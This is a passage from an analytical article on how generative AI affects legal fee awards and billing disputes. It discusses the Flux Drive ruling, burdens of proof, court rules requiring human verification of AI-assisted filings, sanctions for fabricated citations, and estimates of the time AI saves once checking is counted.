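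In March, Engelland heard similar requests at Legalweek, a legal technology conference in New York. Some clients there wanted proof of savings on particular matters, and others had issued guidelines refusing to pay for certain services if AI performed them. Taken literally, such a refusal goes further than any of the three complaints, because the client would pay nothing even for necessary and honestly recorded work. Firms asked how much AI was saving often replied that they were still gathering the data.

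So far, most clients have seen little of the savings from AI. *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt* (Colliander, 2026) gives the results of a survey of about 130 in-house lawyers in Europe and the US, conducted for a 2026 report by Juro, which sells contract software to in-house legal teams. While 79 percent thought clients should pay less if AI makes the work faster, 84 percent had seen no noticeable fall in fees or billed hours, and one in ten said their costs had gone up. Only 7 percent said their firms had openly introduced AI tools. The sample is small, and Juro stands to gain if in-house lawyers are unhappy with outside firms. The answers also don't establish that firms overcharged anyone, since clients who rarely learn when a firm uses AI can't easily tell what it saved.

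Part of the saving from AI may never have been available to clients. Firms routinely write off some of the time their junior lawyers record because they doubt that clients will pay for it. According to Thomson Reuters, firms collect payment for an average of 85.6 percent of associates' work. If AI removes mainly the time that firms used to write off, the lawyers work less and the firm saves money, but the client's bill stays the same.

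### How common hourly billing still is

Meanwhile, the average firm's rates rose 7.3 percent in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters. Persuit, a company whose platform lets law firms bid for work, reports that associates at the largest US firms charge an average of $798 an hour this year, 33 percent more than in 2023. Many things besides AI push up rates, including strong demand and competition for lawyers, but higher rates still reduce the savings from shorter hours. A client whose lawyer needs half as long for a task pays less unless the rate at least doubles. But much legal work has not become twice as fast, and a 33 percent rate increase almost exactly cancels a 25 percent reduction in hours.

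The predicted move away from hourly billing has been slow. In Thomson Reuters' 2025 data, 90 percent of spending on legal work still went through standard hourly arrangements. 8am, which sells billing and payment software mostly to small and midsized firms, analyzed data from more than 60,000 of them. Ambrogi (2026), in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*, reports that 47.7 percent billed only by the hour in the first half of 2026, slightly more than a year earlier. Another 10.3 percent billed only flat fees, and the rest used both. Flat fees made up 15 percent of all invoices, down from 16 percent.

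The use of flat fees varies widely by type of work. They accounted for 87.7 percent of the invoices that traffic firms sent, but only 6.7 percent in civil litigation, where nobody knows at the start how hard the other side will fight. The litigation figure is the most relevant to fee shifting, which arises out of lawsuits. When a paying party objects to a litigation bill, it will usually be looking at hours, which should already exclude any time AI saved.

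By contrast, *Alla väntar på att något ska hända med advokatarvodena* (Eriksson, 2026) reports that a Persuit manager told the Financial Times that about 80 percent of the work on its platform uses alternative fees. But companies use a bidding platform to compare prices, so Persuit's customers are a poor guide to other companies. The manager also said that clients look to law firms for guidance on how to price AI, while the firms wait for the clients. Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, expects that firms will eventually charge fixed fees for routine work and bill by the hour for complex work.

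Some firms would welcome fixed fees. Leaders at Norton Rose Fulbright call them a "viable win-win" in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*. A fixed fee gives the client a predictable cost and lets the firm keep whatever it saves by working faster, at least until the next round of bids.

### Why a paying party can't simply bargain

All of these demands come from clients, and Colliander points out that until the Flux Drive ruling, negotiations and tenders had mostly settled who benefits from AI. A client chooses the firm and agrees to the rate before the work starts. It can require or forbid AI, ask for a record of the time saved, and hire another firm if the answers don't satisfy it. Some clients can make that threat credibly, since 44 percent of in-house lawyers in Juro's survey said they would feel comfortable handling the legal risk themselves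 even if they halved their spending on outside lawyers.

A paying party has no such power. It first sees the bill when the work is over, and it had no say in whether the opposing lawyers used AI or how well they used it. The client may also scrutinize the bills less if it expects someone else to pay them. Under the Colorado statute, a defendant with a strong jurisdictional argument knows from the start that winning before trial will bring a fee award. Because it might lose, it still has some reason to watch the cost, but less than a company that will pay every invoice itself.

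The judge's review has to make up for this missing negotiation, which is the best reason to take complaints about overbilling and excess hours seriously. In 2018, for example, an Ontario judge cut a costs claim partly because AI would have shortened the lawyers' preparation. A paying party has a much weaker claim to a share of the savings when the hours were honest and efficient. Citigroup can ask for 20 percent off because it can offer future work in return, but a party under a court order has nothing to offer, and the law entitles it only to a reasonable fee, which is $2,500 in the invented example.

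The paying party could still benefit indirectly from the terms clients negotiate with their law firms. Courts set the hourly rate by looking at the market, so if AI discounts became common for a certain kind of work, the prevailing rate for that work would fall and the paying party could ask the judge to apply it. The itemized invoices that some clients now demand could help even sooner. An invoice showing that a firm used AI on a task, and how long the task took as a result, would give the paying party a specific entry to challenge.

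## The case against an automatic reduction

A paying party cannot bargain with its opponent's lawyers, so it may ask the judge to reduce the bill simply because those lawyers used AI. An automatic reduction might take 20 percent off every research entry, with no finding that any particular hour was unnecessary. Flux Drive argued in general terms that AI should have lowered the bill but identified no hours to strike, so its argument suggested a cut of this kind.

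### Hours that never reach the bill

An honest hourly bill already leaves out the time AI saved. In the hypothetical research job, which takes 5 hours with AI instead of 10, the lawyer bills only 5 hours, so a 20 percent cut would remove an hour of necessary work that the lawyer did.

A paying party can fairly say that nobody outside the firm knows whether the hours are honest or the work was efficient, but an automatic cut is a poor remedy because it takes the same share from every firm. Suppose the rate is $500 an hour and the cut is 20%. A lawyer who worked 5 hours and recorded 10 would still collect $4,000, which is $1,500 too much, while a lawyer who honestly recorded 5 would collect $2,000, which is $500 too little. A judge who suspects padding does better to question the suspicious entries.

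Reporting hours honestly doesn't guarantee a lower bill either, because firms may raise their rates as their hours fall. LawFuel's *BigLaw Billing Rates Hit $3,000 as Judge Pushes Back* (2026) describes a judge who rejected a partner's rate of $3,000 an hour and valued the time at $1,600, although the firm still collected $22.67 million. If most firms raise their rates together, the going rate rises too, and judges have less to compare a rate with. Even so, the remedy for a high rate is to examine the rate, because cutting the hours would reduce fees just as much for firms that had kept their rates steady.

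### The duty to check

The panel in Flux Drive's case pointed to lawyers' duty to check the cases they cite, a duty much older than generative AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a federal trial court certifies that its legal arguments have support, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." State ethics rules add duties of competence and honesty towards the court, and they require senior lawyers to supervise others' work. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, lets a judge charge lawyers for the extra costs and fees they cause by unreasonably and vexatiously dragging out a case. The law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of AI orders includes a Colorado case in which Judge Wang found such an award appropriate because a lawyer's misrepresentations had imposed "unwarranted costs" on a public body.

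AI makes checking more important because its errors can look like ordinary citations. A 2025 general order from the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions*, warns that current AI platforms do not guarantee the accuracy that legal writing requires.

The Tenth Circuit dealt with unchecked AI output three times in less than four months. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, decided in December 2025, it ruled against a woman who had sued her employer for discrimination and had no lawyer. As an alternative ground, it dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. According to Casemine's commentary on the decision, *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*, her brief contained eleven citations to decisions that do not exist.

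The $1,000 sanction in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* followed in February 2026. Amarsingh admitted that ChatGPT had produced seven nonexistent cases in her brief, and that she had not checked them or two quotations she attributed to real cases. The Tenth Circuit judges wrote that lawyers have a "fundamental duty to the court" to confirm that the cases they cite exist, support the point and contain the quoted words. They also wrote that there is "nothing inherently problematic" about using generative AI in legal practice.

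The $1,000 went to Frontier to offset what it had spent responding to the flawed brief. Unchecked AI output can thus shift the work and cost of checking to the other side. The court also sent its decision to Maryland's disciplinary authority for lawyers. It based the sanction partly on the lawyer's candor and remorse, and partly on how novel lawyers' use of AI still was when she made the mistake in January 2025. A lawyer who made the same mistake now would have a harder time arguing that the technology was new.

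The Tenth Circuit decided *Biglow v. Dell Technologies Inc* in March 2026. Kevin Biglow, a former Dell employee without a lawyer, had cited five cases in his reply brief that did not appear to exist, and his motions had similar problems. The court imposed no sanction, but it warned Biglow, and all lawyers and self-represented litigants who appear before it, to cite real cases that at least arguably support their point.

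None of these three decisions concerned a law firm's bill. They show that a lawyer who uses AI has to spend time checking its output, but not how much time is reasonable.

### The court's new rule

The Tenth Circuit's rule on human review of AI-assisted filings takes effect on January 1, 2027, along with other rule changes. According to its *FRAP and Local Rules* page, the court opened the proposed revisions for public comment on September 18, 2026 and published the final version on November 20.

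InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on a Reuters report, notes that the proposal also applied to people without lawyers. A human would have had to check the document's citations, quotations and legal analysis, and confirm that it met procedural and ethical requirements.

In Henderson's shorter description, the adopted rule requires lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. From January, if someone violates the rule, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, affirm the judgment, or dismiss the appeal. It can also impose a monetary sanction or make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

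Brownstein's lawyers did their work before the rule took effect, but they already had to check that work. Christopher Wolpert, the court's clerk, told Reuters that existing rules require lawyers to verify the accuracy of their filings, and that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that failed to comply. The new rule adds a certificate and spells out the penalties.

Courts disagree about whether such a certificate is useful. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, dropped a similar proposal in 2024 (*Court Action on Proposed AI Rule*) after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. But a trial court in the same circuit has since widened its requirement to verify AI output. Snell & Wilmer's *Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI Related Local Rule* explains that the requirement covered only people without lawyers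 until an October 2025 order extended it to everyone. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires a person responsible for the document to verify any part that AI produced or modified.

Judge Wang's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, in the District of Colorado, goes further. It requires a certificate with every filing, whether or not anyone used AI, and everyone who helped draft the document must sign it. An opponent can learn from the certificate that a firm used AI, but not how much time the AI saved.

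### How many hours checking can justify

A lawyer's duty to check AI-assisted work can explain some of the hours on a bill, but not an unlimited number. Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, and under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task.

The Tenth Circuit's cases involved two kinds of error, one harder to find than the other. Biglow cited *Burton v. Ghosh*, but the volume and page number he gave were for a different case, *Blixseth v. Credit Suisse*. Anyone who looks up the citation can see the mistake almost at once. Amarsingh's brief also cited two real cases for propositions they did not support, and finding that kind of error requires reading the cases.

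Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and a lawyer spends 2 minutes confirming that each one exists and 15 minutes reading the relevant pages. The checking takes 8.5 hours. A judge could readily accept a bill for 8 or 9 hours of checking, but a bill for 40 hours would need an explanation, such as long quotations or unusually complicated precedents. The judge could also ask why a senior partner had done the simple lookups.

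The firm would have billed some of those 8.5 hours even without AI, because a careful lawyer who finds a case by hand also reads it before citing it. A firm shouldn't charge for reading the same pages twice, as "research" and then as "verification", unless the second reading had a separate purpose.

The necessary time may also fall as the tools improve. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who tracks court cases involving invented citations, has found fewer such cases worldwide this year. Charlotin attributes the decline to greater awareness of the problem and better AI models. Lawyers would still have to look up and read what they cite, but they would spend less time replacing bad citations and rewriting the arguments that relied on them.

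### Rewarding the slower firm

A cut that applies only to firms that use AI would favor those that don't. Suppose one firm does the hypothetical research job by hand and bills 10 hours, while another uses AI and bills 5. A 20 percent reduction for AI use would leave the first firm's fee at $5,000 and lower the second's from $2,500 to $2,000, so the paying party would owe two and a half times as much for the same research done by hand.

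A firm could avoid an automatic reduction by not using AI or by not disclosing that it did. Where a court requires a certificate about AI use, hiding that use would mean misleading the court, so the reduction would fall on firms that used AI and admitted it. Courts that want lawyers to be open about AI would have good reason not to reduce fees automatically.

However, the effect on most large firms would probably be small because their income comes mainly from clients. Embry (2026), in *Gina Passarella’s Powerful Talk At Legal Geek*, reports that the more sophisticated in-house lawyers are not waiting for their outside firms to respond to the efficiencies AI can bring. A firm that gave up AI to protect an occasional fee award could lose those clients. Hourly billing also deters firms from using AI much more than the reduction would. In the example, switching to AI already costs the second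 firm $2,500 in billed time, five times the $500 it would lose to the reduction.

The incentive argument is stronger for lawyers who rely on fee awards, such as many who bring civil rights cases for clients who can't pay. Their earnings depend largely on what the judge considers a reasonable bill. If using AI meant a lower award for the same hours, they would have a reason to avoid it.

But the argument does not protect a firm that is simply slow. A judge could hold both firms to the hours a competent lawyer with ordinary tools would need. That would remove the penalty for using AI, but the judge would have to decide how long the work should take, and the parties may spend a lot of money arguing about it.

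### Rough justice and the cost of arguing

The Supreme Court has repeatedly discouraged expensive disputes about fees. In *Fox v. Vice* (2011), a candidate for police chief in a Louisiana town sued the incumbent under federal and state law, then conceded that his federal claims were invalid. The justices had to decide how much of the defense's legal bill he owed when only some of his claims were frivolous. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous court that trial judges should not become "green-eyeshade accountants", and that the goal of fee shifting is "to do rough justice, not to achieve auditing perfection." A judge may use an overall sense of the case and estimate how the lawyers spent their time.

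An inquiry into a firm's use of AI could easily become the kind of audit Kagan had in mind. The paying party might ask for the firm's prompts, drafts and usage logs, and the firm would object that they reveal confidential legal work. Each side might then hire an expert to say how long the research should have taken.

The likely saving may not be worth that expense. A 10 percent cut in the first fee award against Flux Drive would have saved it about $11,500. If each side's lawyers had spent 15 hours on the AI question at $500 an hour, the argument would have cost $15,000, not counting experts. Flux Drive might have had to pay all of it, because the district court also made it pay for work the defense lawyers did after their first fee request.

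Rough justice can also help the party paying the fees, though. Because judges may estimate time, they need not reconstruct every search the lawyers ran to conclude that a firm spent too long on research. In *Fox*, the court set aside the fee award because it might have covered too much. The defendants could recover only the fees they would not have incurred without the frivolous claims. Kagan's approach therefore allows a modest cut if the judge knows the case and can explain the estimate. An automatic percentage would be even quicker to apply, but it would depend only on whether the lawyers had used AI.

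## Who must prove the effect of AI, and how other courts have ruled

American courts worked out who must prove what in a fee dispute decades before lawyers had generative AI. The Supreme Court set the main rule in *Hensley v. Eckerhart*. The fee applicant must show that it is entitled to fees and document its hours and rates. If the records are inadequate, the judge may reduce the award. The Court also expected applicants to leave excessive, redundant or unnecessary hours out of their requests. It did not require lawyers to account for every minute, but said their records should at least identify the general subject of the work.

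The Tenth Circuit asks for more detail. In *Case v. Unified School District No. 233* (1998), it called for "meticulous, contemporaneous time records" that show how many hours each lawyer spent on each task. Colorado's state courts require a party seeking fees to file its time records, fee agreement and lawyers' qualifications. None of these rules requires the applicant to disclose whether it used AI or how many hours AI saved.

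Once the applicant has filed adequate records, the other side must respond to them specifically. In *Blum v. Stenson* (1984), a New York official challenged fees awarded to lawyers who had won a Medicaid case. Because she had given the trial court no evidence against their hours, the Supreme Court held that she had lost the right to contest those hours before it. Federal appeals courts have since turned this into a general duty. The Ninth Circuit, in *Gates v. Deukmejian* (1992), described a "burden of rebuttal" that requires evidence, and the Eleventh Circuit, in *ACLU of Georgia v. Barnes* (1999), said objections must be specific and "reasonably precise."

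Judges also say that the lodestar carries a strong presumption of reasonableness, but that presumption applies only after the judge has decided which hours were reasonable. It makes it hard to argue for a further discount from a properly calculated lodestar. It is not evidence that the applicant's hours were reasonable in the first place, for example that research billed at ten hours should have taken that long.

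### Whether the Flux Drive panel moved the burden

Colliander writes that the ruling puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the bill is inflated. Read alone, that would relieve fee applicants of their duty under *Hensley* to show that their hours were reasonable, but a three-judge panel cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The facts also fit the ordinary rule. The district judge had the firm's time records and reviewed them before making the first award. The Rong defendants had therefore met their burden, and Flux Drive had to respond with evidence.

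The panel therefore seems to have applied the existing rule to a new kind of objection. The new point is that a law firm's use of AI does not by itself cast enough doubt on a documented bill to make the fee applicant justify the hours again. Flux Drive needed the opposite rule, under which a firm that used AI would have to prove that it had passed on the savings.

The exact wording could still matter in a close case. Suppose a fee request includes 10 documented hours of research done with AI. If the paying party offers no evidence, the applicant gets all 10. If the paying party's expert explains why a competent lawyer with the same tool would have needed 6, and the applicant doesn't reply, the judge has good reason to allow 6. The burden of proof affects the result when the judge finds both sides' experts equally convincing. Under *Hensley*, the applicant should then lose the 4 disputed hours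 because it must prove that its hours were reasonable. If the paying party bore the full burden on AI, it would have to pay for them.

Judges rarely call a fee dispute a tie and usually choose a number between the two experts' figures, so the wording would change few awards. But a law firm that quotes the Flux Drive ruling to avoid explaining weak records would be claiming more than the panel granted. Under the Tenth Circuit's older cases, a billing entry that reads only "research, 10 hours" can fail even if no one mentions AI.

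### Evidence that only the law firm has

The rule is harder on the paying party when the dispute is about AI, because the firm holds almost all the evidence of what the software did. A lawyer's time entry doesn't show that an AI tool produced a first draft in four minutes, or that the tool's first three answers were useless. Many lawyers also put several tasks in one entry, a practice called block billing, which makes it impossible to tell how long the research took.

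The firm's prompts and usage logs would fill some of these gaps, but the paying party would have trouble getting the prompts. American courts protect papers that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, and they give the strongest protection to papers that reveal a lawyer's thinking. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a copyright suit brought by authors, a federal judge in California gave that protection to prompts the authors' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT. Those lawyers were investigating their claims, not doing legal research, but a prompt asking for the weak points in a client's position would reveal at least as much of a lawyer's thinking. A log of dates, users and session lengths would reveal much less, so a judge could more easily order a firm to hand it over.

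This imbalance is the best argument for making the applicant prove what AI saved. The Supreme Court has said that, in fairness, a party ordinarily should not have to prove facts that only its opponent knows. But in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), it warned that this principle has many exceptions. In that case, parents challenging a school's plan for their disabled child had to prove that the plan was inadequate, even though the school knew more about it. The Court noted that the law gave the parents ways to get information, including a right to see the child's records.

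Whether the paying party needs the firm's files also depends on its objection. It needs logs or drafts to prove overbilling, but it can prove excess hours without them, because the legal test is how long a competent lawyer would have needed. An expert can estimate that time by reading the finished motion and counting its issues and authorities, without seeing any prompts. Flux Drive could have obtained such an estimate without its opponents' cooperation.

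Law firms have reason to keep better records before anyone objects to their fees. In Law360's *4 Tips For Using AI To Max Fee Awards*, lawyers at Crowell & Moring advise colleagues who seek fees in New York commercial lease disputes to set up an efficient billing structure and to verify research and calculations that AI produced. A firm that follows this advice will be able to explain its hours if its opponent questions them.

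### What worked in a $10 million fee dispute

A fee order from the court where Flux Drive sued doesn't involve AI, but it shows which objections persuade a judge. In *AECOM Technical Services, Inc. v. Flatiron AECOM, LLC*, Martínez ruled on legal fees from a dispute over the design of express lanes on a Colorado highway. AECOM Technical Services, the designer, had won about $5.3 million from Flatiron, the joint venture that hired it, and had defeated Flatiron's counterclaim for about $263.5 million. Their contract required Flatiron to pay AECOM's reasonable fees for defending against the counterclaim.

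AECOM first asked for $9,580,515 and said it had left out the work on its own claim. Flatiron doubted this and asked for limited discovery, in which one side can make the other disclose evidence. Federal judges rarely allow discovery in fee disputes. The committee that drafted the federal rule on fee motions expected it to be useful only "on rare occasion", and Colorado's state courts require good cause. Martínez allowed it because he wanted to hold AECOM to its promise. AECOM then filed a sworn statement from one of its lawyers dividing the fees between the two sides of the case, and withdrew $282,294.65 for work on its own claim.

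The withdrawn sum was about 3 percent of the first request. The same share of Flux Drive's first award would be roughly $3,400, which would not pay for much discovery. But the method was cheap, because it led to one lawyer's sworn statement and no search of the firm's computers. It also worked because Flatiron was testing a specific promise. If a firm swore that its lawyers had checked all AI-assisted research, as Brownstein's side asserted in Flux Drive's case, a paying party could similarly ask the firm to identify the entries for the research and for the checking. Flux Drive might have learned this way whether the firm had billed for reading the same cases twice.

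Both sides in the AECOM dispute hired fee experts. Flatiron asked for a hearing to question AECOM's expert, but Martínez refused because he found the written record adequate. A paying party may therefore be unable to challenge a weak estimate through cross-examination, and should submit its own expert's figures in writing.

Flatiron's expert, Steven Tasher, noticed that the hourly rates of AECOM's main lawyers had about doubled after the court ruled that Flatiron would have to pay. The lead partner's rate, for example, rose from $500 to $980. AECOM's lawyers replied that a discount negotiated by an insurer had ended. Martínez thought the timing looked "convenient", but he accepted each lawyer's average rate over the whole case as a fair measure. He noted that Flatiron had not challenged any lawyer's average as unreasonable. He then decided on his own initiative to cut the rates of two associates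 whose averages were higher than those of most of the firm's senior lawyers.

| Flatiron's objection | Cut Flatiron wanted | Cut the judge made |
|---|---|---|
| No biographies for 19 people on the bill | $1,580,818 | $31,272, for seven people he still knew too little about |
| Rates that about doubled in 2024 | At least $1,139,266 | None for the increase, but $90,900 for two associates' rates |
| Work for a separate state court case | $74,051 | $26,373, most of which AECOM had conceded |
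| Redoing a badly prepared request for costs | $62,193 | $62,193 |

Flatiron did best when it identified a specific task and explained why it should not pay for it. Martínez struck two entries because they described events that did not match anything in the federal case. He took 25 percent off five others that mentioned the state case, after AECOM's lawyer said the discussions had been almost entirely about the federal one. He also removed about $17,000 for work on disputes over expert witnesses, much of which AECOM could have avoided by making its concessions earlier.

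But the itemized cuts totaled only about $228,000, from a starting figure of $10.3 million. About $1.77 million more came off under the remaining objections, mainly about heavy use of senior lawyers and AECOM's failure to separate its two kinds of work. That amount appears to include the $282,294.65 AECOM had withdrawn. Martínez said he would apply a percentage reduction for the mixed records. He agreed with Tasher that senior lawyers could have delegated some tasks, such as reviewing and coding documents, but he did not think it inherently unreasonable for them to draft briefs.

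Judges can therefore reduce fees by a percentage if they can connect the reduction to a fault in the records. A firm that recorded research, AI prompting and checking in one block could face such a reduction if the paying party showed that some of the time was excessive and no one could tell from the records how much.

AECOM received $8,293,733.56 of the $9,981,188.75 it was still seeking, or 83 percent. Flatiron had argued for at most $3,636,254.20. The order is an imperfect guide to Flux Drive's position because AECOM's right to fees came from a contract. Martínez explained that the Tenth Circuit examines fees less closely and accepts less detailed task descriptions when it enforces a contract than when it applies a federal fee-shifting statute. A party paying fees under a statute might therefore do somewhat better with the same objections.

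Flatiron appealed, and a unanimous Tenth Circuit panel affirmed the judgment for AECOM in a published decision, according to Law Week Colorado's *10th Circuit Court of Appeals opinions for August 14* (2026). The arguments listed in the article concern the trial, the contract and counterclaims that Flatiron tried to add late. They do not include the fee order, so the panel does not appear to have reviewed Martínez's decision to allow discovery on fees.

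### Comparing the two sides' hours

A paying party can use its own lawyers' bill as evidence without any discovery. Flux Drive's lawyers worked on the same jurisdiction motion as Brownstein's. If they had spent 30 hours opposing it and Brownstein had spent 120 hours bringing it, the gap would have needed explaining. The Ninth Circuit said in *Ferland v. Conrad Credit Corp.* (2001) that such a comparison is a useful guide, but accepted that the winner may have had good reasons to spend more time.

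The comparison would need adjusting in Flux Drive's case. The defendants had to prepare sworn statements from Rong and Wang and write the legal argument from scratch, while the plaintiffs could respond to a finished motion. But the plaintiffs had to find evidence of contacts with Colorado, and the defendants did not have to do that. A useful comparison would cover a task that both sides did, such as researching when a loan to a Colorado resident gives a Colorado court jurisdiction.

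Using its own bill also carries risks for the paying party. If Flux Drive's lawyers used AI and still took as long as Brownstein's, their records would support the fee award. If they did not use it, Brownstein could ask why Flux Drive paid for manual research while arguing that AI makes the work faster. The records may also contain confidential details about Flux Drive's strategy against Sparks, who remained in the case.

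### Ontario judges and the lawyers who did not use AI

The decision most favorable to a paying party came from Ontario in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.*, the defense asked a plaintiff who had lost an injury claim to pay its costs, including about C$900 for legal research. Justice A.C.R. Whitten thought the defense lawyers should not have needed to research the subject from scratch. He added that if they had used AI, "no doubt counsel's preparation time would have been significantly reduced," and he reduced the amount claimed.

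Whitten criticized lawyers for not using AI, whereas Flux Drive objected to the bill of a firm that had used it. Whitten relied on his own sense of what the research required and cited no measurement of how much time any particular product would have saved.

Ontario's costs rules make such a remark easier to act on. The loser there normally pays part of the winner's costs, and the judge sets a sum that is fair overall, considering what the loser could reasonably have expected to pay. The judge does not have to justify each hour removed. American judges have less freedom when they estimate. In the Kansas library case, for example, the Tenth Circuit held that a judge may not ignore evidence of market rates in favor of the rates he usually grants. That ruling concerned rates, but a judge who cut hours because of a general belief about AI could face a similar objection.

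People often cite *Drummond v. Cadillac Fairview* (2018), another Ontario decision, alongside *Cass*, but it is mainly about whether the loser has to pay for the winner's research tools, and it favors firms that use them. The paying party had objected to a charge for computer-assisted legal research. Justice Paul Perell considered such research a necessity in modern practice and said a winner could recover its cost if the expense was appropriate for the case. He expected further advances in AI and thought courts should encourage them.

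### A chatbot as an expert on fees

Lawyers have also tried to use AI output as evidence of what a fee should be. In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), the Cuddy Law Firm asked the city to pay $113,484.62 plus interest for representing a child with disabilities in two administrative hearings about his schooling. Its hourly rates ranged from $375 for the most junior associates to as much as $600 for senior lawyers. To support those rates, the firm cited answers from ChatGPT-4 as a "cross-check" on other sources, according to ABA Journal's *Use of ChatGPT to support fee bid is 'utterly and unusually unpersuasive'*.

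Judge Paul Engelmayer awarded $53,050 plus interest, or 47 percent of the request. He found the requested rates higher than those awarded by courts in the district to comparable lawyers, and to some of the same lawyers. He wanted to know what special education lawyers in that part of New York were paid, but the firm's sources other than ChatGPT did not deal specifically with that field. Law360's *Law Firm Scolded For 'Misbegotten' ChatGPT Use In Fees Bid* quotes him as saying it was "misbegotten at the jump" to treat a chatbot's conclusions as a useful gauge of rates for such specialized work.

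The rates would have been too high even without ChatGPT, so it did not cause the reduction. The firm gained nothing by citing it, and lost some credibility. The ruling is about rates, but a paying party that asked a chatbot how long a motion to dismiss should take would face the same problem. The chatbot would give an answer without describing the cases behind it, and nobody could question it about how it reached the number. A controlled test in which lawyers did comparable work with and without the AI tool would be much better evidence.

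### Fees that AI mistakes create

Aside from Flux Drive's case, the best-known recent American rulings on AI and legal fees concern invented citations. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge overseeing part of a California insurance case found that about 9 of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong and that at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. He ordered the two law firms responsible to pay about $31,100, most of it for his own time and the rest towards the other side's fees.

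In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated and ordered the lawyer to pay the court $10,000. It refused to compensate the opponent because the opponent's lawyers had not alerted the judges to the fabrications, and apparently had not noticed them until the court raised the matter.

These rulings involve a simpler kind of proof than Flux Drive needed. A lawyer who spends six hours looking for cases that don't exist can produce a time entry for those hours and show that the bad citations caused them, but a paying party that wants a discount because its opponent used AI has no such entry.

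### Three English sums

English courts have considered both the price of an AI tool and the savings it might bring. Lee discusses *Foster and Hitchens v Wargrave on Thames Housing Association*, in which two tenants in their seventies challenged an order to leave their home. The dispute was about whether the housing association could use their electricity charge to pay for power in communal facilities. The tenants could not get legal aid or afford a lawyer. They borrowed money from a relative and paid £124 a month over 12 months for an AI research tool, which they used to find authorities, research the law and prepare submissions.

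They won, and on November 19, 2026 Mr Justice Sweeting allowed them to recover the full £1,488 from the association. He substantially reduced their claim for their own time. English law has separate, restrictive rules on what people without lawyers can recover for their time, so the reduction can't be taken as a ruling that AI had saved them the missing hours.

The tenants could easily prove their cost because they had bought the subscription specifically for this case at a fixed price. A law firm that uses one subscription for hundreds of clients would have to work out what share belongs to a single lawsuit, and might have to treat the whole sum as overhead.

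The Patents Court ruling that Lee compares with Flux Drive's case came earlier in 2026 and concerned money the lawyers had not yet spent. English judges often approve a budget for each stage of a case in advance. One party asked Mr Justice Richards to reduce the defendant's budget for disclosure, the search for documents that the other side is entitled to see, arguing that AI should make disclosure cheaper. He declined to do so on that ground.

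A budget should be the easiest place to win this argument. The lawyers have not yet worked the hours, so they cannot answer that an honest bill already reflects the savings. Software suppliers can also quote a price for disclosure work. In *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), an English judge approved the use of predictive coding, an earlier form of AI that learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are relevant. The parties had about 3.1 million documents to search. Estimates for the software ranged from £181,988 to £469,049, plus monthly hosting charges, compared with at least several million pounds for a manual search.

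## Whether AI saves lawyers time once checking is counted

Software that sorts three million documents obviously takes less time than people reading them. The saving is less certain in legal research and drafting, because a lawyer has to check what the software produces before relying on it. AI saves time on such a task only if

time to prompt + time to revise + time to check < time to do the task by hand

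A fair comparison of work done with and without AI includes the time spent reading cited cases in both. For work done with AI, it also includes the time spent on prompts that produced nothing useful and on replacing false material.

### How the answer changes with errors, tasks and stakes

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often ChatGPT gets citations wrong. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with another name. About 25 percent of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

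Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and takes 24 hours to write without AI. With AI, the lawyer spends 2 hours on prompts and 4 on revising. Checking the cases at 17 minutes each, as in the earlier example, takes 8.5 hours. Replacing each false citation takes another 45 minutes.

| Model and share of false citations | False citations expected | Hours spent replacing them | Total hours with AI | Hours saved |
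|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 25% | 7.5 | 5.6 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1, 6.57% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o (mid-2024), 1.23% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 9.2 |

AI saves time at all three error rates. But a model that never invented a citation would save only 1.5 hours more than GPT-5.1, because the lawyer would still spend 8.5 hours checking the citations even if they were all real.

The type of task can affect the time saved more than the error rate does. A lawyer can quickly check an answer when the tool points to its source, such as the page that gives a payment date. Checking whether a memo has missed an important case takes much longer, because the lawyer has to repeat much of the search. If the lawyer in the example spent 8 hours looking for missed cases, the saving with GPT-5.1 would disappear.

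The cost of a mistake affects how much checking is worthwhile. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-generated briefs because skipping the check would cost them more. At $500 an hour, a two-minute lookup costs about $17. If every false citation led to a $1,000 sanction, skipping the lookup would cost an average of $66 per citation with GPT-5.1, but only $12 with the best GPT-4o release. A lawyer who used that release and considered only money would stop looking up citations, although the professional duty to check would remain. If the sanction were $10,000, skipping the lookup would cost an average of $123 even with that GPT-4o release, so looking up citations would again save money.

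In criminal defense, a mistake can harm the client far more than a financial loss would. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85 percent of the public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

### Yuvaraj's argument

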